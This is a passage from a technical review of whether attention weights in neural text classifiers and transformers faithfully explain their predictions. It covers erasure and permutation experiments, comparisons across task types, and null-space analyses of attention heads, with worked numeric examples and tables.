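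A two-class model might assign four items attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and class scores of 0.5, −1, 2 and −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.25, so the prediction is positive. Suppose items are erased in order of attention, and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 each time. The sum falls to 0.08 after the first erasure, then rises to 1.17 after the second because that item was evidence against the prediction. It drops to −0.5 after the third, which flips the prediction. The gradient ranking starts with the third item, which has a score of 2, and erasing that item alone brings the sum to −0.19 and flips the prediction.

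Gradients are also an imperfect guide, because they ignore how much weight an item has. A word can strongly favour the winning class but contribute almost nothing because its weight is tiny. In 14 of the 24 models that Serrano and Smith trained, erasing the single item with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than erasing the most-attended item. The gradient ranking's advantage must therefore come mostly from cases that need several erasures.

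Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight corrects for this. In all 24 models, erasing the item with the largest product flipped more decisions than erasing the most-attended item. The gap was largest in a flat network for Amazon reviews with a convolutional encoder, which mixes information only between nearby words. Erasing the most-attended word flipped 8.1 per cent of its decisions, while erasing the word with the largest product flipped 35.4 per cent. So in more than a third of these reviews, the decision depended on one word's hidden state, and a different word usually had the highest attention weight.

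Attention weights are therefore informative when combined with the direction of each item's effect, but much less informative alone. Whether this is a problem depends on what the weights are meant to show. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that the highest weights might mark the items that push hardest towards any class, not just the predicted one, and their flip test would not detect this. But people who show a heatmap next to a prediction usually mean the highlighted words to be reasons for that prediction.

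The recurrent flat networks attend to hundreds of words, most with tiny weights, but under every ranking a large fraction of the words had to be erased before the decision flipped. For some models and rankings that Serrano and Smith plot, the median fraction was at or very near 1. This is possible partly because the remaining weights are rescaled. Once the erased words account for 95 per cent of the original attention, rescaling multiplies every remaining weight by 20, so the decision depends on words that originally received little attention. Those words must have favoured the same class, because the decision did not flip. Even if no smaller set of words would have flipped the decision, a list of several hundred would be of little use to a reader as an explanation.

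### Encoders with less context

Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder spread evidence from a few informative words across the hidden states of many others. To check, they trained two more versions of each network. One has a convolutional encoder, which lets each word's hidden state draw on at most two neighbours on either side. The other has no encoder, so the attention layer combines the word vectors directly or, in the hierarchical networks, sentence vectors built from them.

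The results supported the suspicion. Flat networks with convolutional encoders changed their decisions after far fewer cumulative erasures than flat networks with recurrent encoders. The difference was smaller in the hierarchical networks, probably because a text has few sentences, so a sentence's close neighbours already make up much of the text. The fraction that had to be erased fell steeply when the networks had no encoder. In the flat Amazon model without an encoder, at most 12.4 per cent of inputs needed more than half of their words erased under any of the four rankings.

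Erasing single items gives similar results, with one exception. The next table gives the percentage of inputs on which erasing the most-attended item flips the decision, whether or not erasing the random item also flips it.

| Dataset | Attention over | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Sentences | 9.2 | 4.5 | 20.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | Words | 9.3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
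| IMDB | Sentences | 14.4 | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| IMDB | Words | 14.6 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
| Amazon | Sentences | 10.3 | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| Amazon | Words | 7.9 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
| Yelp | Sentences | 10.4 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| Yelp | Words | 8.3 | 12.9 | 15.5 |

For all three review datasets, but not for Yahoo Answers, the top item matters more as the encoder mixes in less context. Serrano and Smith suggest that topic words such as "computer" or "basketball" are clear signals even without context, whereas "like" or "love" barely helps distinguish a rating of 8 from a rating of 9. If so, erasing one word would seldom reverse the topic classifier's decisions.

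That suggestion also makes the results for reviews harder to interpret. If a model without an encoder is less certain of its decisions, any disturbance will flip them more easily, whether or not its attention weights are good explanations. Random erasure did mostly flip decisions sooner in these models, especially on Amazon, so part of the increase in the table probably comes from decisions that were easier to flip. This problem affects the comparison between rankings less, because that comparison applies different rankings to the same model. Attention improved there too. Without an encoder, it did about as well as gradients or better, though the product of the two was often still more efficient.

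However, contextualisation cannot be the whole explanation. Even without an encoder, erasing the most-attended item changed the decision for at most 41.4 per cent of inputs in any model. Models without an encoder were also 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with the recurrent encoder, depending on the dataset and design.

### How far do the results extend?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace state limits that later summaries often omit. They tested only a handful of attention variants, and they do not treat gradients or deletion as the truth about importance. They acknowledge that there is no objective threshold for how strong a correlation should be. They also acknowledge that the trained attention layer may be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, a point Wiegreffe and Pinter made central to their published reply. The conference version of the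 paper repeatedly confines its conclusions to recurrent encoders, a considerably narrower scope than its title suggests.

Serrano and Smith examined only the final attention layer of classifiers. They note that lower layers in large models and multi-headed attention, which transformers use, might work differently. Ranking items by gradient often finds a smaller set that would flip the decision than ranking them by attention does, but it doesn't establish the size of the smallest such set.

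In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), other researchers repeated the permutation test and also found that an ordinary LSTM's output changed little on several datasets. However, the output changed significantly in LSTMs trained to make their hidden states differ more from one another. Small changes under permutation are therefore not inevitable with a recurrent encoder.

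The 2019 results are still cited for models very different from those tested. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review of clinical systems, cites Jain and Wallace when it warns anaesthetists against reading a high weight on one moment of a brain recording as the cause of the predicted depth of anaesthesia. The warning is a sensible default, but the diabetes task was also a clinical prediction, and its output for positive cases did depend on where the attention went. Developers have to test whether the same is true of their particular monitoring system. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies largely concerned encoder models in classification tasks, and it runs new interventions on language models instead of assuming that the old results carry over.

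Developers do run such tests, and attention sometimes passes. *CVTA* (2026) describes a model that predicts irregularly sampled measurements, including hospital data, and uses Serrano and Smith's method of erasing and rescaling. Erasing the three most-attended variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), which the paper presents as evidence that the weights are faithful. The narrow interval rules out chance, but it doesn't establish that the weights rank the variables correctly, since erasing three heavily weighted variables will usually raise the error somewhat. Showing that the ranking is correct requires a larger increase than erasing other variables produces, and ideally no other ranking's top three would produce a larger one.

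## On which tasks does the prediction depend on where attention goes?

Most of the recurrent models whose predictions barely changed when attention was moved were classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues suspected that the task explained these results, so they changed the attention weights in three kinds of task. Single-text classifiers usually lost at most a few points of accuracy, while models that compare two texts or translate lost most of their ability.

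### One text, two texts and translation

In the single-text tasks, models rated film and Yelp reviews and sorted news articles by topic. In the paired tasks, the model reads a second text that determines what matters in the first. For SNLI and MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. For the CNN task, it answers questions about news articles, and for bAbI, about very short artificial stories. The translation models worked between English and German. Their scores are in BLEU, which measures how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

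The table gives results for recurrent models with standard attention. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy, except in the last two rows, which use BLEU points.

| Dataset | Original score | Weights shuffled after training | Equal weights imposed after training | Equal weights in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 83.4 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 90.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
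| AG News | 96.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −7.8 | −6.3 | −0.5 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.0 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −27.6 | −28.7 | −26.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −54.8 | −55.9 | −30.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −67.8 | −63.4 | −44.4 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | −29.7 | −29.4 | −10.4 |
| News Commentary translation | 12.6 | −12.1 | −11.8 | −8.7 |

With shuffled attention weights, the SNLI model is right 34.7 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among three labels, and the Multi30k model scores 1.6 BLEU, which is close to zero. The losses on single-text tasks are far smaller, but some are still substantial. On IMDB the error rate rises from 9.3 to 14.4 per cent, and a hierarchical network for Yelp reviews loses 10.7 points.

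### Lost information and unfamiliar weights

A score can fall because the learned weights carried information that the rest of the network can't supply, or because the output layer receives a mixture of hidden states unlike any in its training. The last two columns help separate these causes, because any drop that remains when a model is trained with equal weights is one that training could not make up.

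On IMDB, imposing equal weights on a finished model lowers its score by 6.3 points, but training the model with equal weights lowers it by only 0.8. Most of the 6.3-point drop therefore occurs because the finished model wasn't trained with equal weights. (Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a similar uniform baseline.) On SNLI, training with equal weights recovers only 1.1 of the 42.9 points lost. The CNN and Multi30k models fall in between. Training recovers about 25 of 56 points for CNN and 19 of 29 for Multi30k, so a good part of their drop also comes from imposing weights the models weren't trained with.

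Vashishth and colleagues report that models trained with equal attention weights had average relative losses of 49.5 per cent on paired tasks, 51.2 per cent on translation and 0.1 per cent on single texts. The last figure seems to be a mistake, since their results imply about 0.6 per cent, but that is still far smaller than the other two losses.

The other 5.5 points on IMDB still matter, because the finished model classified those reviews correctly with its own weights and incorrectly without them, even though a different model could have classified them correctly with a plain average. A heatmap describes one trained model, so the loss from removing the learned weights after training is more relevant for judging the heatmap, although it mixes the two causes. The loss with equal weights during training shows whether the task needs learned attention at all.

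### Is attention over a single text only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that attention over a single text is really a gate. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1, letting more or less of it through. They start from a known type of gated layer,

f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

where X is the input, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and σ is the sigmoid function. They let f leave the hidden states unchanged, let g compute each token's relevance score, and replace the sigmoid with softmax. The result is each hidden state multiplied by its attention weight. In paired tasks and translation the score also depends on another text or on the state of the translation so far, and they hold that the reduction then fails. They conclude that single-text weights "do not reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction".

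Replacing sigmoid with softmax matters more than it may seem, because softmax makes tokens compete for weight. The relevance scores that softmax turned into weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give sigmoid gates of 0.89, 0.5 and 0.5. If the second score rises to equal the first, the first token's attention weight drops to 0.47, while its sigmoid gate stays at 0.89. One can still call attention a gate in the looser sense that it scales each token's contribution.

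In that looser sense, however, paired attention is a gate too. The two relevance scores are

single text: eₜ = v·tanh(Whₜ + b)

paired texts: eₜ = v·tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

where v, b and the matrices W are learned and q is the final hidden state of the network that read the other text. For any one hypothesis, W₂q is a constant, just as b is. The paired model therefore scales the premise's tokens with the same kind of function, except that the hypothesis sets the constant.

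The route the information takes does differ. In the paired models as Vashishth and colleagues describe them, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can influence the answer only by changing the weights. Equal weights remove the hypothesis from the computation, and the premise alone gives the classifier almost no information about the answer. The 33.9 per cent on SNLI therefore follows from the design, whether or not the heatmaps highlighted sensible words. A model that also passed the hypothesis directly to its classifier would presumably lose less.

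Translation depends less on where attention goes. With equal weights, the decoder, which writes the translation, gets the same average of the source sentence at every step. It has to determine which part to translate next without help from attention, but a Multi30k model trained this way still reaches 20.9 BLEU.

Even if attention weights act as a gate, knowing which tokens they let through could be quite informative, because shutting out a token changes what reaches the output layer. The gating argument also can't explain why the positive predictions of Jain and Wallace's diabetes classifier depended on the weights while the news classifier hardly reacted, since both models read a single text with the same kind of attention. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, treat the attention score in single-text classifiers as a measure of a token's significance,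 which is compatible with its being a gate.

The IMDB figures show that a trained model's predictions can depend on its attention layer even when another model could be trained with that layer replaced. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) still repeats the stronger claim that attention in single-text tasks is just a gate unit, to support the view that a replaceable attention layer is unlikely to explain anything.

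Vashishth and colleagues say that attention weights correlate with feature importance when the weights depend on two texts. They found that erasing the most-attended token, compared with erasing a random one, changes the output more in paired tasks and translation than in single-text tasks. This shows a larger effect, but it doesn't show that attention ranks the words better. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compared attention with five other ways of scoring input words and found some strong correlations for recurrent models, but only on simple single-text tasks. It also recommends against using such agreement to evaluate attention, since nobody knows which ranking is correct.

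### Can people tell which heatmaps matter?

Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators to judge heatmaps from IMDB and bAbI. For each dataset, the annotators saw a mix of 100 examples with original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and decided whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was above 0.8 on both datasets). The table gives percentages of examples.

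| Weights | Right answer, relevant words | Right answer, irrelevant words | Wrong answer, relevant words | Wrong answer, irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 79.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| IMDB, shuffled | 9.5 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| bAbI, original | 97 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| bAbI, shuffled | 9.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 |

Shuffling the attention weights made most of the heatmaps meaningless on both datasets. The IMDB model's accuracy fell only from 91 to 84 per cent, while the bAbI model's fell from 98 to 24 per cent. Yet with the original weights, the annotators found the highlighted words relevant in 84 per cent of the IMDB examples and 98.5 per cent of the bAbI ones. A reader could not have told from these heatmaps that the bAbI model depended on its weights much more than the IMDB model did.

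One original IMDB heatmap gave the most weight to "great", "too" and "bad", in a review whose writer calls a film great and regrets that it isn't available on home video. Vashishth and colleagues take this as a sign of gating, because the weights highlight both positive and negative opinion words. The heatmap is probably better read as another example of Serrano and Smith's finding that attention weights carry no information about which answer a word supports.

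### Accuracy and individual predictions

A fall in accuracy can understate how many predictions changed, because shuffling may also correct some wrong answers, which cancel out an equal number of new errors. IMDB has two classes, and its accuracy fell by 5.1 points from a starting error rate of 9.3 per cent, so between 5.1 and 23.7 per cent of decisions flipped. Vashishth and colleagues also repeated the permutation test with its original measure, the median TVD. Even when one token held more than three quarters of the attention, the median change was considerably smaller in single-text tasks than in the others.

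The gap between the two kinds of measure is widest in translation. When Moradi and colleagues shuffled the attention weights for one output word at a time, 33 per cent of function words (such as "the" and "is") and 6 per cent of content words stayed the same. Function words made up 68 per cent of the output, so roughly a quarter of all words stayed the same. The shares rose to 68 per cent of function words and 21 per cent of content words when they counted every word left unchanged by at least one of three methods, which were shuffling the weights, making them equal and removing the top weight.

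A model can therefore score close to zero on BLEU even if a fair number of its words don't depend on where attention goes. In the BLEU experiments the model attends wrongly at every step, and each wrong word becomes part of the context for the next. The word-by-word test also shows that dependence varies within a task. The end-of-sentence marker was still predicted under at least one of the three changes in 94 per cent of cases, which suggests that the decoder tracks length in some other way. For content words, by contrast, attending to the top-weighted source word alone was usually enough, as 83 per cent stayed the same when it received all the attention.

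### Attention that ignores the input in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use self-attention in every layer to rebuild each token's vector from the vectors of other tokens. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in a growing number of layers of BERT, a pretrained transformer they had adapted to classification, and of a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification.

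They reason that self-attention is more than a gate, because a token's weight depends on which other token is attending to it. A simpler explanation is that shuffling attention weights disrupts more of the computation in BERT than in a recurrent classifier. BERT uses attention itself to contextualise tokens, so shuffling the weights in an early layer corrupts every hidden state computed after it.

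In the translation transformer, the worst damage came from shuffling the first step of the decoder and the cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the source sentence. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) helps show which of these losses reflect a real need for learned attention. It describes translation transformers whose self-attention always followed a fixed bell curve over neighbouring positions. An English-German model of this kind scored 30.3 BLEU, against 30.0 with learned self-attention. Fixing the cross-attention as well lowered the score to 21.1, and a single learned cross-attention head brought it back to about 28. As in the recurrent models, learned weights were hardest to replace where they connect one text with another.

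In classification, accuracy also depends more on attention when the task involves comparing two texts. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, trained transformers with attention weights that were learned but identical for every input. Accuracy on film review sentences fell only from 92.2 to 91.2 per cent, but on RTE, an entailment task with two texts, it fell from 76.9 to 59.2, which they attribute to the missing attention between the two texts. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, gave pretrained models constant, averaged attention weights and trained only a new classifier on top. For RoBERTa, one of the models, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.87 on review sentences and from 0.78 to 0.69 on MultiNLI, another entailment task.

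In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) extend this to models trained to predict text. They found that language models of about 500 million parameters kept over 92 per cent of their average accuracy on seven tasks when their attention maps were the same for every input. Random guessing already scores 39.9 per cent on that average, so the result is weaker than the 92 per cent figure suggests.

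Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, went further and froze random attention weights before training. Their model classified Yelp reviews slightly more accurately than a standard transformer, at 92.6 per cent against 90.6. On a retrieval task, where the model must give the value of one key from a list of key-value pairs, its accuracy was 11 per cent, against 100 for the standard transformer. The list and the query form a single sequence, so the number of texts can't be the decisive factor. Retrieval depends on where attention goes because the position of the answer changes with the query, whereas a favourable word in a review suggests a good rating wherever it appears.

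## Why can attention move far while the output barely changes?

A 179-token review has 179 attention weights, but a two-class model reduces them to a single weighted sum before it makes a prediction. Many different sets of weights must therefore produce the same prediction, and the arithmetic of the sum determines how many there are and how much they can differ.

### Counting the equivalent weightings

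Keep the hidden states fixed and change each weight αₜ by an amount δₜ. The new weights must also add up to 1, so the changes must add up to 0. In the two-class formula that Jain and Wallace use, the prediction stays exactly the same if the weighted sum does, which requires

Σₜ δₜsₜ = 0

Two equations therefore restrict T unknowns. With C classes, the model computes C weighted sums, but softmax gives the same probabilities if all of them rise by the same amount, so only the C − 1 differences between them need to stay fixed. The changes in attention must also sum to 0, which makes C equations. Unless some of these equations are redundant, T − C independent directions of change remain. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the task has two classes, so 177 directions remain. Softmax never produces an attention weight of exactly zero, so the weights can move at least a small distance in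 each direction.

The number of directions in which the weights can change without changing the output doesn't determine how far they can move. With three tokens and two classes, there is one such direction. If the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the tokens' class scores are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the weightings that give the same output range from 0.70, 0.30 and 0 to 0.85, 0 and 0.15. The range ends where a weight reaches zero. If the class scores are 3, 0 and −1 instead, the first token's weight has to stay between 0.77 and 0.83. Few readers would call any of these weightings a different explanation.

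A long text offers many more ways to move attention without changing the output. If one token has a class score above the original weighted sum z and another has a score below it, splitting all the attention between them in the right proportion gives exactly z. For example, if z is 2 and the two scores are 5 and 1, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. When both tokens originally had almost no weight, the new heatmap is about as far from the old one as the JSD allows, but the output is identical.

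When few tokens lie on one side of z, attention cannot move far without changing the output. If a positive diabetes record has only one word above z, and the model attends mostly to that word, any weighting that gives the same output must keep most of its weight on it. This would explain why the adversarial search found only similar heatmaps for these records.

### Tokens with similar class scores

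Most tests allow the output to change a little, so it helps to know how much a given shift of attention can do. Let M be half the summed absolute change in the weights, M = ½ Σₜ |δₜ|. This is the share of attention that moves, because every increase at one token needs an equal decrease elsewhere. The arriving share adds at most M times the highest class score, and the departing share takes away at least M times the lowest. The same argument works in the other direction, so

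|Δz| ≤ M × (highest sₜ − lowest sₜ)

In the three-token example, exchanging the first and third weights moves 0.7 of the attention. The class scores 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 have a range of 0.2, so the output can change by at most 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. With scores of 3, 0 and −1, the range is 4 and the limit is 2.8. Both changes reach their limits because the attention moves from the highest-scoring token to the lowest. Most shifts change the output by less than the limit. With scores of 3, 3 and −1, for example, moving 0.7 from the first token to the second does not change the output.

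Since M can't exceed 1, the range of the class scores limits how much any reweighting can change the output. In the first example, every attention distribution gives a probability between 0.870 and 0.891. If every token in a text has a class score on the same side of zero, no attention distribution can flip the decision.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured something close to this in LSTM classifiers. They wrote the model's output as an attention-weighted sum of per-token scores and calculated what it would predict if all the attention were on one token. In one film-review sentence, most single tokens already gave nearly the final probability. Across the tokens of correctly classified texts, this single-token probability averaged 0.887 for AG News and 0.625 for IMDB. As those averages would suggest, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 (a score that combines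 precision and recall) less for AG News, by 3.9 points, than for IMDB, by 13.4. The hockey and baseball posts fit this pattern less well, with a high average of 0.811 but a loss of 14.1 points. An average can hide a few tokens with very different scores, and the bound on how much the output can change depends on those tokens.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* measures the similarity between hidden states with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text. A value near 1 means that the hidden states all point in nearly the same direction. For ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for randomly directed vectors. Any weighted average of vectors in a narrow cone also lies in that cone, which the paper offers as a reason why shuffling the attention weights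 often changes the output so little.

This is suggestive, but conicity doesn't determine the range of the class scores. For example, the hidden states (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a conicity of 0.95. If the output layer uses only the second coordinate, multiplied by 4, their class scores are 4 and −4, and moving all the attention from the first to the second changes the probability from 0.98 to 0.02. Similarly, the LSTM's conicity on the diabetes data was 0.61, higher than the 0.50 for Amazon reviews, but its positive predictions depend heavily on where attention goes.

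### Confident predictions

A change in the weighted sum can also almost disappear when the model converts the resulting score into a probability, because the sigmoid function is nearly flat at both ends. A drop in the score from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982, while an equal drop from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. The slope at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.002 at p = 0.998.

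This makes the adversarial search much easier for confident predictions. With ε = 0.01, a prediction with a score of 6 stays within the limit for any new score above about 4.4, while a prediction with a score of 0 has to stay between about −0.04 and 0.04. In the confident case, the search can use any weighting that gives a score in the allowed range, not just those that leave the score exactly the same.

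In the film review with "waste", shuffling the weights changed the predicted probability of 0.01 by a median of 0.006. If the probability rose to 0.016, the weighted sum rose by nearly half a point. Near a probability of 0.5, the same change in the sum would have moved the prediction by about 12 percentage points. A small TVD alone could therefore mean either that the attention shift did little or that it changed the weighted sum a fair amount when the prediction was already very confident. Reporting the change in the weighted sum alongside the TVD would separate saturation from the other causes.

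### One word's evidence in many hidden states

Different words can have similar class scores because the text repeats itself, as when a review calls a film dull, slow and badly acted. The encoder can also make the scores similar by copying evidence from one word into the hidden states of others.

Suppose "terrible" has a class score of −6 and every other word in a sentence has a score of 0. Moving all the attention from "terrible" to another word raises the probability of a positive review from 0.002 to 0.5. Now suppose the encoder passes 90 per cent of that score on to every other position. The same shift raises the probability only to 0.0045. The prediction still depends on "terrible" as much as before, but barely on the attention weight at that position. Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders suggested this kind of copying.

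In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, punctuation made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6 per cent of the LSTM's attention. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 10.5 and 34.0 per cent. A comma carries little information about a restaurant, but the hidden state at the comma may summarise the words around it.

Tutek and Šnajder tested the explanation by training LSTMs with a penalty on the squared distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word. They call this tying. In a preliminary experiment, they also stacked extra LSTM layers, which give information more chance to spread. The table shows how many points F1 fell when they shuffled the attention weights.

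| Dataset | One layer | One layer, tied | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 18.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 14.1 | 43.2 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 43.3 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The tied single-layer models performed about as well with their own attention weights. On IMDB, F1 fell from 88.3 to 87.1. Simply attaching the word's vector to its hidden state had little effect on most datasets, presumably because the copied evidence was still there. The loss on IMDB was 14.0 points.

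The table is less clear-cut than it looks, for two reasons. F1 can fall to zero if a model predicts only the negative class, even though half of its answers may still be right, so these losses can exaggerate the damage. The losses near zero could also come from models that learned almost equal attention weights, which shuffling barely changes. Tutek and Šnajder had this problem with dot-product attention until they changed how they initialised the attention parameters. The increase from tying is harder to explain in these ways because it appears on all four datasets.

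*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* reports a similar experiment with two other training methods. The "Orthogonal LSTM" removes from each hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier hidden states. The "Diversity LSTM" leaves the network unchanged but adds conicity to the training loss. On IMDB, it reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy fell more on questions about CNN articles, from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.3 per cent with the Orthogonal LSTM.

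Both kinds of model reacted more to permutation than the ordinary LSTM. On several datasets they also flipped their decisions after far fewer cumulative erasures, so the words with the most attention came closer to explaining the decision on their own. The two exceptions were question answering, where the ordinary LSTM already flipped quickly because it attended to the answer itself and could not give it once it was erased, and paraphrase detection, where flips came late, which the paper attributes to the need to read the whole sentence. On Yelp, the Diversity LSTM gave only 3.1 per cent of its attention to punctuation.

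The two experiments are good evidence that similar hidden states are a cause of the small changes in output. They don't show how much of the effect in any particular LSTM comes from copying by the encoder and how much from repetition in the text, because retraining changes the rest of the model too.

Transformers also mix information heavily. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each hidden state in BERT. A word's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position fell from 30.6 per cent after the first layer to 10.7 per cent after the last. Yet a learned linear transformation matched 93 per cent of the final hidden states to the right input word. Hidden states can therefore share a lot of information and still be distinguishable, which is another reason to look at class scores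 directly.

### The null space of a transformer head

A transformer's attention head produces a weighted average of value vectors, Σₜ αₜvₜ, for each token that attends. If each value vector has d numbers, a change in the weights leaves this output untouched when

Σₜ δₜvₜ = 0 and Σₜ δₜ = 0

The first condition gives d equations and the second gives one more. At least T − d − 1 independent directions of change satisfy them all, and these changes form a null space. With 1,000 tokens and value vectors of size 128, the null space has at least 871 dimensions. The calculation for classifiers was a special case, with C − 1 score differences in place of the d numbers.

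Brunner and colleagues derived this result, and call attention weights "identifiable" if the head's output determines them uniquely. In BERT, where d is 64, the weights are not identifiable for long inputs. If different weights give exactly the same head output, everything the model computes from that output is also the same, not only the final prediction.

Attention weights can't be negative, which again limits how far attention can move. A step along a direction has to stop when the first weight reaches zero, so a token with a tiny weight can block any direction that would reduce it. Brunner and colleagues note that if one token has all the attention, there may be no other weights that give the same output. An experimenter can remove a token from the heatmap entirely only if some weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors equals the head's output. If the removed token had nearly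 all the weight, its value vector must be close to such an average, and 871 free dimensions do not guarantee that.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the head must also be able to compute the alternative weights. A head gets its relevance scores by multiplying a query vector for the attending token with a key vector for each token it might attend to. The number of entries in these vectors limits the rank of the score table, which is its number of linearly independent rows. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB and constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens. All of the alternatives needed score tables with a rank above the head's limit of 64.

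That evidence is limited because the alternatives were built from random combinations, and random tables nearly always have full rank. But the objection should still hold for a single attending token. If the keys stay fixed, a query of 64 numbers can produce only a 64-dimensional family of attention distributions. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes 64 equations, which generically leaves only isolated solutions. The null space still explains the results of tests that set the attention weights directly, because those tests bypass the queries and keys.

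Bhardwaj and colleagues also shrink the null space by giving the value vectors as many dimensions as the token vectors (512) and adding the heads' outputs. In their IMDB model, this left no null space for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Classification accuracy was comparable to the usual design's, or better.

### Effective and efficient attention

Any part of an attention distribution that has no effect on a head's output can be removed before drawing the heatmap. Brunner and colleagues do this by subtracting the component of the weights that lies in the null space of the value vectors. They call the remainder effective attention. It has the smallest sum of squares of any set of numbers that would give the same head output.

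*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) compared effective attention with ordinary attention in BERT on five language tasks. Ordinary attention often falls heavily on the separator token, a marker that BERT places at the end of each text. On most tasks, effective attention gave much less weight to this marker and to punctuation. On an entailment task, vertical stripes, which appear when every token attends to the same few tokens, dominated an estimated 27.9 per cent of ordinary attention maps and 11.5 per cent of effective attention maps.

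Effective attention need not add up to 1, and its entries can be negative. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose efficient attention, a version that also requires the weights to keep their original sum. They argue that efficient attention is always a probability distribution, and that it restores attention's role as an explanation because each head output has exactly one efficient attention distribution.

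Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 0, 1 and 3, and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The head's output is then 0.04.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Original weights | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Efficient attention | 0.70 | 0.43 | −0.13 |

Both versions reproduce the output of 0.04. Effective attention gives no weight to the first token, whose value is zero. Efficient attention contains a negative weight, which disproves the claim that it is always a probability distribution. It also raises the second token's weight from 0.01 to 0.43, a weight the model never computed. Choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares makes the answer unique, but this is a mathematical convention and doesn't show which weights the output depended on.

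In their counterfactual test, Naim and Asher replaced each attention weight αₜ with 1 − αₜ in small classifiers like those Wiegreffe and Pinter used. They calculated the efficient attention for both sets of weights and compared the predictions. The predictions differed on all four datasets, by average distances of 0.06 to 0.18, and they conclude that different efficient attention leads to different predictions.

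The replacement also changes the total attention weight. The new weights add up to T − 1, which is 178 for a 179-token review, and the projection preserves that sum. For three tokens with class scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the probability rises from 0.888 to 0.981. If the experimenter rescales the new weights to add up to 1, the probability is 0.877, so nearly all of the change in this example comes from the larger total.

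A change in the attention weights can also alter a head's output without altering the model's prediction. The LSTMs in the 2019 studies had a hidden size of 128 in each direction, so the weighted sum has 256 numbers. For a 179-token review, any change in the weights will generally alter at least one of those numbers, which makes efficient attention identical to ordinary attention. The weights can still move in all 177 directions that leave the prediction unchanged. Naim and Asher's results reflect this. They describe the efficient versions of the original and adversarial weights as practically the same, but by one of their measures, an L2 distance, the two differ by 0.15 to 0.70 depending on the dataset.

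### Other heads and later layers

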